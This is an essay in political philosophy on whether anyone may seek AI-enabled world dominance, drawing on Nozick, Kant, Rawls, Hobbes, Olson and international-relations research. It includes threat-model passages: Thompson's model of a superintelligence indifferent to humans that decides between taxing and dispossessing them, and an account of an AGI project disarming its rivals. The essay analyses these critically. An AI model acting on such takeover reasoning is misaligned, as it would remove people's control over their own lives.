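Nozick's argument starts from the separateness of persons. Someone who sits through painful dental work to avoid worse pain later both bears the pain and gets the benefit. A society has no single life in which harms and benefits add up in this way. "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives," he wrote, so sacrificing one person for the others simply uses that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* says he dismisses utilitarianism too easily, because a utilitarian need not believe in a social super-person and may just think that smaller harms are better than larger ones, whoever bears them. Richard Arneson objects in *Side Constraints, Lockean Individual Rights, and the Moral Basis of Libertarianism* (2011) that Nozick slides from "to some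 extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may be a good reason to resist such trades without being a reason to refuse all of them. Nozick himself left open whether side constraints could give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

Nozick's constraints also don't rule out domination, because they forbid killing, theft and coercion but not merely having the power to coerce. He describes how one protection agency could come to dominate a territory without violating anyone's rights, and he would let it stop outsiders from using risky methods of enforcement if it compensates them. A company that won an unbeatable lead in AI through fair trade and then left everyone alone might violate none of his constraints. A constraint against domination needs the further argument that people are wronged simply by being at someone else's mercy.

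Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009), a reconstruction of Kant's political philosophy, offers one argument for treating non-domination as a constraint. It holds that each person has a right to independence, which means deciding which purposes to pursue with their body and belongings, with nobody else as their master. Ripstein's earlier article *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves without a trace. He has done no harm, but he has wronged you, because it was up to you to decide how your bed was used.

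The nap is an actual trespass, so extending the point to unused power requires a further argument. Kant argued that even well-meaning people wrong one another if they stay in a condition where each person's rights depend on what somebody stronger happens to think right. The remedy is public law that binds everyone, including those who enforce it. Kant allowed individuals, but not states, to force their neighbours to join them under such a law. This permission did not let anyone impose private rule on others.

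In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argues that liberty may be restricted only for the sake of liberty. A restriction on everyone's liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberties they share, and an unequal arrangement must be acceptable to those with less liberty. Rawls gave liberty what he called lexical priority over economic gains. Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that one requirement has lexical priority over another if we must uphold it no matter how many times we have to violate the other.

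Rawls ranked liberty above wealth and welfare only in societies well enough off to sustain free institutions, and he did not rank it above survival. He discussed city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree by treaty to enslave them instead. He thought this might be less unjust than the killing, provided that the slavery was not hereditary and the states were roughly equal, so that the citizens of each ran the risk of capture. Rawls could apparently accept some domination in place of death, but his conditions seem to rule out a bid for AI dominance. A country making such a bid expects to be the master, so it does not run the same risk, and its rule might last for generations.

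### What the constraint forbids and permits

The constraint is that no one may seek, take or keep unchecked power over other people's basic liberties. It applies to both companies and states, whether friendly or hostile.

The constraint includes the word "keep" because an actor might become dominant without aiming to. Moral philosophers disagree about whether constraints govern what people intend or what they cause (Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, *Deontological Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). If only intentions matter, a government could say that it was trying to cure diseases and merely foresaw that its AI systems would leave it in charge of the world. If causing matters too, a laboratory could break the constraint because its research went better than expected. A duty not to keep such power covers both cases, because whoever ends up with it must bring it under the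 control of the people it affects.

The constraint still permits many actions. A state may repel attacks, guard its models against theft and use force to break up another state's bid for dominance. It may also deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence involves a threat to interfere, but that threat is checked when others can retaliate too. It becomes domination when one side could strike first without fearing retaliation. States may also agree to limit AI training and inspect one another's data centres, since each then submits to a rule that it helps to control. Whether they may impose the limits on countries that never agreed depends partly on who can give consent for a population.

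An AI system that neutralised every rival's missiles would protect its owner, but it would also leave the rivals unable to resist whatever the owner did next. A non-domination constraint would permit building such a system only if the owner shared it or put it under joint control. Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union for a similar reason, though Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him.

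### Seeking dominance to stop a worse power

The hardest case for the constraint is one where refusing to dominate leads to worse domination. Suppose a brutal state is months away from a decisive strategic advantage and would use it to rule everyone harshly and permanently. A milder state could gain that advantage first. If it holds back, the brutal state will rule its citizens along with everyone else.

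Before resorting to domination, the milder state may sabotage the brutal state's project or help other countries become strong enough to resist. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant allowed states to unite against an "unjust enemy" to take away its power to do wrong, and even to make its people adopt a constitution less inclined to war. But he did not allow them to divide its territory or abolish it as a state. Neutral countries such as Brazil have an even stronger complaint against being dominated, because a right to use force against an aggressor does not include a right to rule anyone else.

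The difficulty remains if only dominance would work. If domination is so bad, critics ask, how can it be right to refuse a smaller amount of it and so bring about a larger one? Rawling, in *Deontology*, states the same reasoning about killing: if the intentional killing of innocent people is bad, a consequentialist will say there should be as little of it as possible, and you may have to kill someone yourself to achieve that. This is the paradox of deontology. (Deontology is the family of moral theories that includes constraints.)

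Some defenders reply that each agent is responsible for its own conduct. A state whose domination would be milder than a rival's still has a duty not to dominate, which differs from a duty to minimise domination by everybody. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) extends this to a person's own future conduct, so that you may not tell a lie now even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad ones later. Critics find this self-absorbed because it seems to put an agent's own innocence above what happens to the victims.

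Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that the paradox depends on misreading the rule against killing. The rule is about how to act towards people. We respect them by treating them in certain ways, not by trying to produce as much respect as possible. If the rule were meant to make killings rarer, it would be odd to care so much about who does them. I find this the better reply, though it mainly removes the appearance of contradiction and does little to comfort those who end up under the brutal state.

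Another reply is that wrongs to different people do not add up, because nobody suffers the total. Few deontologists rely on it, since by the same logic five deaths would be no worse than one. It is even weaker in the case of the brutal state. When a surgeon kills one patient and uses his organs to save five others, that patient loses everything and the others benefit. Here, nearly everyone the milder state would dominate would otherwise live under the brutal one, so most of them gain from its bid, and its appeal does not depend on adding up benefits across people.

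People ruled by the milder state can still object that nobody made it their ruler. A stranger may break into your house to stop a gas leak, but this does not entitle him to keep a key. On that reasoning, an emergency could at most excuse taking power for as long as the danger lasts.

Governments may also say that they have a special duty to protect people, so letting the brutal state win would be as bad as dominating the world themselves. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued similarly that if executions deter enough murders, a government must carry them out. Carol Steiker replied in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005) that murders a government fails to deter are not morally equivalent to its own executions, because an execution is purposeful killing. By the same reasoning, a state that fails to prevent domination has not dominated anybody, although it may have failed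 its people badly.

Treating non-domination as a constraint has a practical advantage when two rival states each sincerely believe that the other would be the worse master. If their goal were to minimise domination, both would have reason to try to dominate, whereas the constraint forbids either from trying. But someone who accepts the constraint only for this reason will have trouble explaining why a state should obey it when that state knows its rival will not.

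### When the stakes pass a threshold

An absolutist about constraints refuses to violate them even when the consequences are terrible. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and with superintelligence in prospect, an absolutist might have to accept that literally. Most people who believe in constraints would rather say that constraints hold only up to a point.

Moore defends this threshold view. Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) explains Moore's position using the example of torture. On this view, we may not torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but if enough people would otherwise die, torture becomes permissible and perhaps required. Some versions of the view set a single threshold for every constraint, while others use a sliding scale, so that a graver wrong needs a greater disaster to justify it.

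Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. Why set it at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand? Thresholds also create an incentive to increase the danger. Suppose rescuers may kill an innocent person only if doing so saves at least a thousand others, and 999 are in danger. They could endanger one more person to reach the threshold, then kill the innocent person and save the thousand. A government seeking dominance could similarly walk out of arms talks or leak weapon designs until the world became dangerous enough to justify its rule. A usable threshold would have to ignore any danger that the would-be ruler had created or chosen not to reduce.

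Moore replies in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that the more stringent obligation prevails, which is the constraint below the threshold and the duty to prevent disaster above it. If he is right, thresholds are not an ad hoc fix. His reply does not locate the threshold, but a vague threshold can still settle clear cases, just as we can recognise a heap of sand without knowing how many grains make one.

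Certain extinction seems clearly to pass the threshold, since it would kill about eight billion people, far more than any threshold philosophers usually discuss. The sliding scale makes this a little less clear, because it sets a higher threshold for greater wrongs, and ruling nearly all of humanity is a much greater wrong than torturing one person. But the people who would lose their freedom would otherwise die, so the question is whether life under the dominant power would be better for them than death. Under most kinds of domination it would be, so extinction would pass the threshold unless the ruler were cruel enough to make life worse than death.

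A threshold is harder to apply when domination would lower extinction risk by only a few percentage points. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent in a multipolar world and 12 percent under a dominant power, and that every catastrophe is extinction. The eight-point reduction saves 640 million lives on average, which seems more than enough to override the constraint. But if a fixed threshold of a thousand lives applies to averages, a reduction of one in eight million would also meet it. Nearly anyone with a plausible safety plan could then claim a right to rule the world, so the constraint would rarely prevent domination.

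Suppose a hundred worlds face the choice, gaining dominance carries no risk, and the dominant power causes no catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. The power saves eight worlds, and twelve are lost regardless. In the other eighty, people would have survived without it, so they lose their freedom for nothing. For every world saved, ten are dominated needlessly. If the multipolar risk were 90 percent rather than 20, the power would save 78 worlds and needlessly dominate ten.

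We accept similar odds with seat belts, which the law requires even though most people who wear one never need it. But a seat-belt law takes away very little, and voters can repeal it.

Cook, in a thesis defending threshold views, describes them as a response to catastrophes that "could only and certainly be prevented" by breaking a constraint. An eight-point reduction in risk is far from certain prevention, and dominance is not the only means if a verified slowdown might achieve as much. Someone could still extend the threshold view to cover risks, but they would have to say how likely the catastrophe must be, and how much the bid for dominance must reduce that likelihood, before everyone else loses their claim not to be ruled.

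### Acting without knowing

Constraints are awkward under uncertainty even without thresholds of that kind. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed this with an example in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. Your moral theory permits killing someone who deliberately attacks others but absolutely forbids killing someone who threatens them by accident. You do not know which kind of threat either skier is.

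If any chance of innocence rules out shooting someone, you can hardly ever shoot, because almost nothing in life is certain. If only certain innocence rules it out, the prohibition hardly ever applies, for the same reason. The natural compromise is to allow some risk, say up to 10 percent. Suppose two skiers each have an independent 9 percent chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but shooting both is forbidden, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then 1 − 0.91², or about 17 percent.

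AI development could raise the same problem. Suppose a company plans ten expansions of its computing power, each with an independent 2 percent chance of giving it a lead that nobody could check. A constraint that limits the risk of each step to 10 percent would permit all ten, even though the chance that at least one produces such a lead is about 18 percent.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers applying the limit to the risk each possible victim faces. This would solve the skier problem, because neither skier faces more than a 9 percent risk of wrongful death. But it has absurd results elsewhere. In one of Huemer's examples, a soldier may not shoot a man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant, but may have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, because each inhabitant faces only a 10 percent risk. For the AI company,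 the method gives the same result as applying the limit to the total risk, because all ten expansions threaten the same people and each of them faces the full 18 percent.

Tarsney suggests judging each choice separately, which would let the company proceed. He admits the drawback that you would be allowed to shoot both skiers with one bullet if you could also shoot them one at a time, but not if a single shot at both was your only option. For AI, I think this drawback is too serious to accept. A company that has decided on all ten expansions has made one plan, and the people exposed to it have good reason to judge it as a whole.

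Tarsney also gives a reason for setting the limit at 50 percent. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a game. Suppose also that keeping a promise counts as better than any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one as worse than any ordinary loss. If the chance that you promised is at least 50 percent, painting gives you at least as good a chance as the game of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. The argument therefore requires you to paint, but it does not if the chance is below 50 percent. Tarsney concedes that this threshold seems too lax for grave wrongs, since a judge should not convict someone who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent. Taking a 49 percent chance of dominating everyone else would also be hard to defend.

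Giving domination infinite disvalue does not help, because it makes every chance of domination equally bad. Martin Smith describes a doctor choosing among three cures for a fatal disease, which have a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a one in a hundred million chance of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But if a death has infinite disvalue, so does any chance of it, and the three cures are equally bad. Likewise, a deliberate bid for world dominance would be no worse than an arms-control treaty that an inspector had a tiny chance of abusing. One remedy is to ignore risks below some very small probability.

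In a deliberate bid for dominance, the wrong is much more certain than the benefit. A government that sets out to gain unchecked power is already doing something the constraint forbids, whether or not it succeeds, and the catastrophe it wants to prevent might never have happened. In the skier case, the benefit is certain, since ten people will live for each skier you shoot, and the wrong is uncertain. This difference fits Tenenbaum's view that risk affects what kind of act someone is performing, rather than simply reducing the weight of the wrong. Driving a truck across a field where children often play is reckless, even to deliver food to a famine, but driving across it in harvest season, when a strictly enforced rule keeps them away, is a different sort of act.

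Huemer would replace absolute constraints with weighted ones, so that a wrong with weight *W* and probability *p* counts against an act by *pW*. In the break-even rule, *W* would measure the wrong of subjecting people to the power, beyond what they lose by it, which *d* already counts. Suppose domination destroys 5 percent of a free future's value and gaining dominance carries no transition risk. The bid is then worth 0.88 × 0.95 = 0.836, compared with 0.80 for staying multipolar. If the bid is certain to be a wrong, it is justified only if *W* is below 3.6 percent of a free future's value. With a transition risk of 4 percent, the limit falls to about 0.3 percent. Even a modest constraint can therefore rule out a bid that would otherwise be narrowly justified.

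The bid also exposes everyone to its transition risk. Martin Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers think people have a right not to have a risk of harm imposed on them, as well as a right not to be harmed. Such a right would count against the bid, but it would count equally against a state that gives up on dominance and keeps racing.

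Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, suggests that constraints may cope better with risk if they compare an act with its alternatives. He proves that any theory that forbids some risky acts and allows others based only on each act's own risk will face trouble like the skier problem. The proof does not apply to comparative constraints, such as one that forbids any act that fails to minimize one's own wrongdoing. He also defends the principle that if two acts are equally good and one is less wrongful, only the less wrongful one is permissible. Under this principle, a state choosing between a bid for dominance and a jointly controlled AI project would have to choose the joint project if it was just as safe. If the bid was a few points safer, a constraint that ranks avoiding wrongs above every benefit would still forbid it, while a threshold view would permit it only if that difference passed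 the threshold.

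## The Hobbesian argument for a single world power

On a threshold view, a bid for dominance is excusable only if a world of rivals is dangerous enough, and the best-known argument that it is comes from Thomas Hobbes. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. Hobbes (1651), in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the book's thirteenth chapter, describes life without a government. The seventeenth chapter, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, explains how people can escape from it. Together they make this argument:

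1. People are so nearly equal in power that anyone can kill anyone else, since even the weakest can use stealth or find allies.
2. They often want things they cannot share, and nobody can be sure that others will not attack.
3. The most reasonable protection is therefore "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as possible until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat.
4. So people with no common power over them live in a state of war. They may rarely fight, but everyone knows that everyone else is ready to.
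5. Promises cannot end this war, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words".
6. Alliances cannot end it either. A small one can lose to a slightly larger one, and a large one falls apart when its common enemy is gone.
7. People can therefore be secure only if they hand all their power to one person or one assembly, and do so for good.

The third step assumes only that some people enjoy conquest. Those who would be content with what they have must then expand too or be defeated. Pomona College's *Liberty of Subjects*, a set of lecture notes, presents the problem as a game in which two people can each attack or wait. Each does best by attacking while the other waits, second best if both wait, third best if both attack, and worst by waiting while the other attacks. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had both waited.

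In the seventh step, Hobbes insists that the power be permanent because people who unite for one war fight each other afterwards. Someone who proposes a temporary dominant power therefore also needs a reason to think the danger is temporary.

Hobbes allowed that a sovereign could gain power by agreement or by conquest. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Liberty of Subjects", he argues that a sovereign cannot wrong a subject, even by killing an innocent one, because the subject has authorised everything the sovereign does. Subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. He also defines liberty as the absence of external obstacles, and concludes that citizens of the republic of Lucca, which had "Libertas" written on its turrets, were no freer than people in Constantinople. James Harrington replied in *Oceana* (1656) that even the greatest official in Constantinople kept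 his life only at the sultan's pleasure, while the humblest landowner in Lucca held his by right. This is an early version of the republican objection to the kindly master.

### States armed with AI

A modern Hobbesian could restate the argument for states:

1. Advanced AI lets rival states do one another irreparable harm.
2. No state can be sure what the others are building or what they intend to do with it.
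3. A lead in AI may become a decisive strategic advantage, so the safest course is to get one first.
4. States therefore race and prepare to sabotage one another, even if each would rather live in peace.
5. Treaties do not stop them, because AI development is easy to hide and nobody can punish a great power that cheats.
6. States can therefore be safe only under one lasting power that can stop anyone from building a rival AI.

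Henry Kissinger and his co-authors came close to the third and fourth steps in his last book, where they predict that states will rush to be first and so face "a security dilemma of existential nature". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises them for assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be decisive, and calls their account "riddled with contradiction". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals who anticipate an aggressive bid for dominance to sabotage it before it succeeds. They think this threat could deter such bids and keep the peace without a single ruler.

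Hobbes knew that sovereigns behaved much as his argument predicts. He compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. But he thought their armed rivalry protected their subjects' industry, so he did not conclude that kings needed a sovereign above them. A farmer behind a guarded frontier can expect to harvest what he sows, which he could not expect without a government.

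Hobbes thought states could do without a common ruler because each state's defences let its subjects work in safety. This remained true for longer after the invention of nuclear weapons than many people expected. The United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other for four decades while most of their citizens went to work as usual. But forts protected subjects because an enemy had to get past them, and no fort stops a nuclear missile, an engineered virus or an AI system that attacks power grids. A state that cannot keep such weapons out can keep its people safe only for as long as its rivals hold back. Hobbes also held that subjects owe obedience only while their ruler can protect them, so the people of such a state might come to owe their obedience to whoever could protect them.

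AI weapons weaken Hobbes's argument for accepting nearly any ruler, but they don't entirely remove it. He thought life in the state of nature was so miserable that nearly any ruler would be an improvement. In a world of rival AI powers, however, people might live well for decades and then lose everything in a week. A Hobbesian can therefore no longer assume that any sovereign is better than none, and has to compare the risks of living under one with the risks of living without one.

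Hobbes's premise of equality is also weaker for states. A weak man can kill a strong one in his sleep, but most countries could not destroy the United States or China. AI could make states more equal or less, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities. If AI spreads these capabilities, every state is vulnerable, as Hobbes supposed every person was, but no one state can easily rule the rest. If AI gives the leading state an overwhelming advantage, that state could rule the others, but it would have little to fear from them unless they might catch up. Self-defence therefore becomes a weaker justification for world domination as domination becomes easier.

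The payoffs may differ too. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, states that feared losing control enough would most prefer that they all wait, and would race only because they did not trust each other. Such states need assurance that the others will wait, which a single world power could provide, but inspections might also provide it.

### From the atomic bomb to the first AGI project

Bertrand Russell drew a Hobbesian conclusion from the atomic bomb. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he wanted the United States and Britain to offer the world an international government and to press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. This plan could have started the war he hoped to prevent. In *The Future of Man* (1951), he predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single government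 with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of these happened, which is some evidence against the claim that heavily armed rivals must unite or perish. The evidence is not very strong, because the world came close to nuclear war at least once, and if such a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to consider the question.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a similar argument about technology in general. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, and a few people out of billions would do it.

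Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop their citizens from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will always be willing to cause destruction. He considers far more effective policing and global governance as remedies. In the extreme case, everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that let the authorities step in before a crime. He does not recommend this, and warns that it could make tyranny easier to establish.

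The hypothesis doesn't imply that the world needs a dominant power. If private citizens could build bombs at home, each state could police its own people to a common standard. If great powers could gain by striking first, the world would need a body able to restrain them, but that body could be under joint control. The hypothesis also sets no end date for the restraint. Nielsen (2024) treats superintelligence as one case of a recurring problem that also arises in genetic engineering and nanotechnology, so a ruler charged with guarding against black balls could always cite another one as a reason to stay in power.

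Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how a single power might emerge without anyone choosing to create it. If developers learn to make AI systems reliably follow the goals they are given, the first project to build AGI must decide whom its systems should obey. The obvious answer is the project's governing board, which would also settle any case that the written rules left unclear. The board would then control the later systems that these AIs built. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone stopped it. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine it automating more than 99 percent of the economy, raising an army very quickly, disarming other powers without bloodshed and preventing rivals from developing superintelligence. The project could hand power back, but unless it chose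 to, everyone else would remain subject to its will, however well it treated them.

For this to happen, AI progress would have to become very fast, stay fast for long enough, and depend little on anyone outside the project. The likelihood also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force and can watch the company or take it over. Cotra's scenarios, in which the government comes to rely on the company's AI, are a reason to doubt this. If one government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold components for making chips until they got access to the model. A consortium of governments would be harder for outsiders to restrain, because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. It might therefore protect its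 members from one another but leave everyone else more exposed.

MacAskill and Hadshar present the note as unfinished work on a line of research they do not plan to pursue. They say we do not know how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and argue only that the possibility is worth taking seriously. They explain how one power might come to rule but, unlike Hobbes, give no reason to think that people would be safer under it.

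### Lions, despots and mutual restraint

John Locke thought it absurd to escape from dangerous neighbours by giving one of them unlimited power. In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he wrote that this assumes people are foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He also argued that a person is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under that of 100,000 separate men, because nobody can be sure that the commander's will is better than theirs.

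Hobbes believed that even the worst government did little harm compared with a civil war, and a Hobbesian can add that rivals now have nuclear weapons. This is a fair argument if a world of rivals is that dangerous. But it does not answer Locke's objection that an absolute ruler remains in the state of nature with his subjects, because they have no judge to appeal to against him. The dangers of rivalry may show that people need a common power, but not that it has to be one nobody can control.

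Kant doubted that a universal ruler would even keep the peace. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argues that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states. AI might make him wrong about the collapse, since a ruler with loyal AI systems could watch every province without depending on governors who might rebel. A world despotism would then be less likely to end in civil war, but its subjects would also lose their best hope of getting out of it. (Whether a single dominant power has in fact made war rarer is a question for historical evidence.)

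The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people need not choose between anarchy and a single ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he writes that republicans have traditionally feared both, because unchecked neighbours and unchecked rulers can both kill people. His alternative is "negarchy", an order whose members restrain one another so that none can attack or rule the rest. His main example is the American union before the Civil War. Its member states gave up fighting one another but kept militias, while the central government had only a small army. The union's collapse into war shows that such an order can fail. Deudney agrees with Hobbes that anarchy becomes less tolerable as weapons become more destructive, and concludes that nuclear weapons call for mutual restraint worldwide. He has since written an essay on superintelligence with Devanshu Singh.

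A Hobbesian will ask who enforces the restraints, since agreements don't hold unless someone can enforce them. Under negarchy, several parties can each do so. A country that makes essential chipmaking equipment could cut off a state that broke an AI agreement, and a jointly run data centre could require several governments' approval before a large training run. These checks work only while the members need one another. Once one member has a decisive strategic advantage, it can ignore the rest, so the restraints have to be in place before that happens.

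Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) gives Deudney some support. Olson observes that no large society is known to have established peace by agreement among its members. Each person would bear the full burden of contributing but get perhaps a millionth of the benefit. Small groups do reach such agreements, because each member gets a noticeable share of the benefit and the others notice if a member stops cooperating. Olson was thinking of hunter-gatherer bands of 50 to 100 people, but even fewer states are able to build the most advanced AI. His reasoning suggests that these states have a better chance of peace by agreement than Hobbes's crowd of individuals had.

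### The bandit who settles down

Hobbes also argued that a sovereign has reason to treat his subjects decently, because no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak. Olson developed a similar idea into a theory of government after reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed.

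A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so his victims have no reason to produce more than they can hide. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can get more by taking only part of what people produce, because they then keep producing. Olson says he has an "encompassing interest" in their prosperity. If he takes a third of any rise in income, he will keep paying for roads or policing as long as each extra unit he spends raises total income by more than three units. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and the roving bandit to a wolf.

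This is only limited reassurance, because the rancher still sets taxes at whatever level brings in the most revenue. If he expects to lose power soon, he gains more by seizing property than by waiting to tax it. His subjects are also as thoroughly dominated as cattle. In terms of the break-even rule, the theory suggests that *u* might be low but gives no reason to expect a low *d*.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the theory to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. The AI is too strong to punish and has no rivals. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything at once, *T* what it gets each period by taxing, and *s* what it gets in each later period after ruining its subjects. Its patience is *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next period relative to this one. Taxing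 forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), while stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore taxes if

$$\delta(S-s)\ge S-T$$

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI spares its subjects when *δ* is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire by making theft more attractive. He also thinks people would fare better with several rival superintelligences than with one, since each would take less to keep people from moving to another. His model leaves out the danger that the rivals might fight.

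### When the ruler does not need subjects

In the model, the AI protects people because ruining them would reduce its later income by *T* − *s* per period. Automation could eliminate that loss. Suppose the AI can fill the mines with machines after it has robbed the miners. If the machines yield 30 per period after costs, *s* rises from 10 to 30, and the patience required to protect people rises to 60/70, or about 0.86. If the machines yield 40, as much as the tax, then no *δ* below 1 is high enough to protect people. A very patient AI is then no safer than an impatient one, because the machines will go on producing for as long as people would have.

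Thompson answers with an argument from comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at mining zinc, its processing power may be worth more on harder problems, so it should leave the mining to them. But comparative advantage shows only that people could produce something of value to the AI, not that their output would be worth more than the land and energy they use. This matters if the AI wants the same land and energy for itself. Horses kept some comparative advantage after tractors arrived, but farmers kept far fewer of them. And if the AI can build more processors cheaply, the processing time it saves by leaving simple work to people is worth little.

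Olson's own account includes a case of rulers with no use for subjects. Hunter-gatherers rarely keep slaves, he says, because captives produce too little beyond their own food to be worth guarding. A self-sufficient AI might likewise not bother to rule us, but if it were the dominant power, we could not move away from it as people can from a hunting band. And with no interest in our output, it would have no selfish reason to avoid poisoning our air.

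Thompson suggests that people could pay such an AI to limit the harm it does, but it is hard to see what they would pay with. An AI that does not need human inputs has little use for human labour, and it could take anything people owned that it wanted. Thompson also notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own power, for instance by fixing taxes in advance, to encourage their subjects to invest. A ruler whose machines do the investing would no longer have this incentive to accept limits.

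The same problem arises if the dominant power is a state that controls obedient AI systems. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, lists the automation of cognitive tasks among the reasons AI could differ from earlier automation. Past autocrats needed farmers to feed them and soldiers to fight for them, but a government that could automate both jobs would have much less reason to care whether its subjects were healthy or content.

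However, human rulers usually have some goodwill, and a little might be enough. If automation made the world economy a hundred times larger, the ruler could keep everyone at today's average standard of living for 1 percent of output. Survival under a human ruler is much easier to imagine than survival under Thompson's AI, which puts no weight on people's welfare. But people would live on an allowance that the ruler could stop at any time, and they could no longer threaten to strike in response.

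## Whether a single dominant power makes war less likely

Hobbes expected a common ruler to end war. Political scientists have tested a more modest claim, that war is rarer when one or two states hold most of the world's power. Their answers depend heavily on what they count. Great-power war, in which the strongest states fight one another, matters most for catastrophic risk. The total number of wars includes many small ones, so it can rise while the great powers stay at peace. Deaths can rise without a great-power war or an increase in the number of wars. In 1994 the genocide in Rwanda killed hundreds of thousands of people while no great power was fighting another.

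This research is mostly about orders already in place, so it bears on the risk of war once one power is dominant. It is less informative about whether rivals would start a preventive war to stop a bid for dominance.

### Two powers, many powers or one

During the Cold War, Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers was safer than one with several. The United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, which deterred both from launching one. Each was also strong enough to restrain its allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz thought a state with several strong rivals would be more likely to misjudge one, because it would have more of them to watch.

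Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer thought the world was safer when powers had to divide their attention among several rivals. If there are five powers, one that watches its four rivals equally can give each only a quarter of its attention, which makes it harder for any two to drive each other into an arms race. States that quarrel over one issue may need each other's help on another, and states outside the quarrel can mediate.

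Wayman argues in *Bipolarity and War* that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Waltz focused on how much power each state has, while Deutsch and Singer focused more on which states are friendly with each other. Two states can hold most of the power while alliances remain loose, as in Europe by the early 1970s. In Wayman's data for the major powers from 1815 to 1965, the share of power held by the top two had almost no correlation with how far alliances had divided the powers into blocs.

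After the Soviet collapse, Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with one great power would be durable and peaceful. He reasoned that the United States was so strong that no state could hope to beat it in a war or a long rivalry, so none would compete with it for first place. The United States also had reason to settle quarrels among other important states, which knew that whichever side it backed would win. This argument requires the dominant power to stay involved, and Wohlforth thought the main threat to peace was that the United States would withdraw.

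Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* agrees that unipolarity rules out great-power war but expects the dominant power to fight weaker states. When there are several great powers, a weak state threatened by one can seek protection from another, and the threatening power may back off to avoid a confrontation. Under unipolarity, no other great power can protect it. Many weak states will give in, but some will refuse because they would lose too much. Since these states cannot be sure that the dominant power will always leave them alone, they may build up their forces or test how much it will tolerate, and it may attack to stop them. If it withdraws from a region instead, the states there may fight one another.

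### Concentrated power and the size of wars

In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published an influential statistical test. They estimated each major power's share of the group's capabilities from its population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, military spending and number of soldiers. If there are *n* powers and *s* is the share of each, their index of concentration is

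$$\text{CON}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum s^2-1/n}{1-1/n}}$$

The index is 0 when all the powers are equal and 1 when one of them has everything. Singer and his colleagues took readings at roughly five-year intervals up to 1965 and compared them with the amount of war among states, measured in nation-months. (A year-long war between two states comes to 24 nation-months.)

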